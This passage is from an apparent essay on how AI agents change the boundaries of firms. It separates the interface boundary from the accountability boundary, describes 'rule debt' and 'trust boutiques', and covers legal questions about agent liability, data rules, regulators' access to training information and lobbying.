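A buyer who can order work from anyone may still be held responsible if it is wrong. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) distinguishes two boundaries that usually coincided before AI agents. The interface boundary is where a user asks for work and software sends it to whoever will do it. The accountability boundary is where somebody keeps the evidence, reviews the result, signs it and answers for it later. AI agents make the interface boundary easy to move, but the accountability boundary can move with it only if the buyer can check the work easily and can transfer responsibility to the supplier.

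A company can hire an outside supplier to read figures off invoices, because mistakes are easy to find and a contract can cover them. An audit opinion, by contrast, is worth nothing without supporting documents and an accountant who will stand behind it. Some work can't be fully handed over even when it is easy to check. A lawyer remains responsible for a brief filed in court even if outside software has correctly verified every citation. Hydari and Muzaffar therefore expect many firms to divide their work, buying or selling the checkable parts separately but keeping the final commitment, its evidence and its review together.

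Firms that move the wrong work create problems for themselves later. Suppose an insurer's staff tell an outside agent, in ordinary language, which claims to pass to a human. Each instruction becomes company policy that nobody owns or tests. When the policy changes, somebody has to find every copy. Hydari and Muzaffar call this "rule debt". The AI teams that wrote the sepsis software had a related problem, since nobody was responsible for the finished product.

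Their theory rests on worked examples rather than data on what firms have done. It also does not imply that firms will be large. A law practice could buy in almost everything except the lawyer's judgement and signature. Klein and Wieczorek foresee firms like this, which they call "trust boutiques", that employ few people and sell accountability for the work of AI agents.

Accountability can also shift as institutions change. In *Going Headless?*, Hydari and Muzaffar cite automated investment advisers, which manage portfolios but still owe clients the duties of a registered adviser. Lawyers likewise use software for much of the document review that people once did by hand. When regulators accept a new way of checking work and insurers will cover its failures, a task that had to stay inside a firm can move outside it.

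### What the law allows

Governments can stop AI from centralising an industry even where centralising would be efficient. Competition authorities can block a merger or force a company to separate its businesses. Privacy laws, and rules that keep data in a particular country, can prevent a head office from pooling data from its branches. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, such rules would leave knowledge with the local manager however good the technology was. Rules that let customers take their data to another company help smaller rivals. Licensing laws may continue to require a human doctor or pilot, and people may want a human judge even if the law doesn't require one.

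The law will also determine whether an AI agent can be a separate business. Hadfield and Koh note that anyone who makes a contract with an agent needs to know whom to sue. One option is to register each agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for everything it does, though courts rarely hold people liable for what they could not foresee. Another is to give agents legal personhood and their own assets, which a court could seize. The first option would keep every agent inside an existing firm's legal boundary, while the second could let an agent operate as its own firm.

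The legal boundaries of AI companies may do less to keep their information private. Regulators can test a finished car without seeing how the manufacturer designed it, but they cannot afford to train a copy of a leading AI model, and testing its answers is not enough to assess it. Hadfield and Koh therefore expect governments to need information about data and training that companies now protect as trade secrets, although sharing it would not change what the companies own.

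Firms also try to change the rules that limit them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that concentrated industries have more capacity to lobby, and that companies whose AI systems choose what people read could influence public debate directly. A firm that grew with the help of AI would be better able to weaken the merger laws meant to restrain it.
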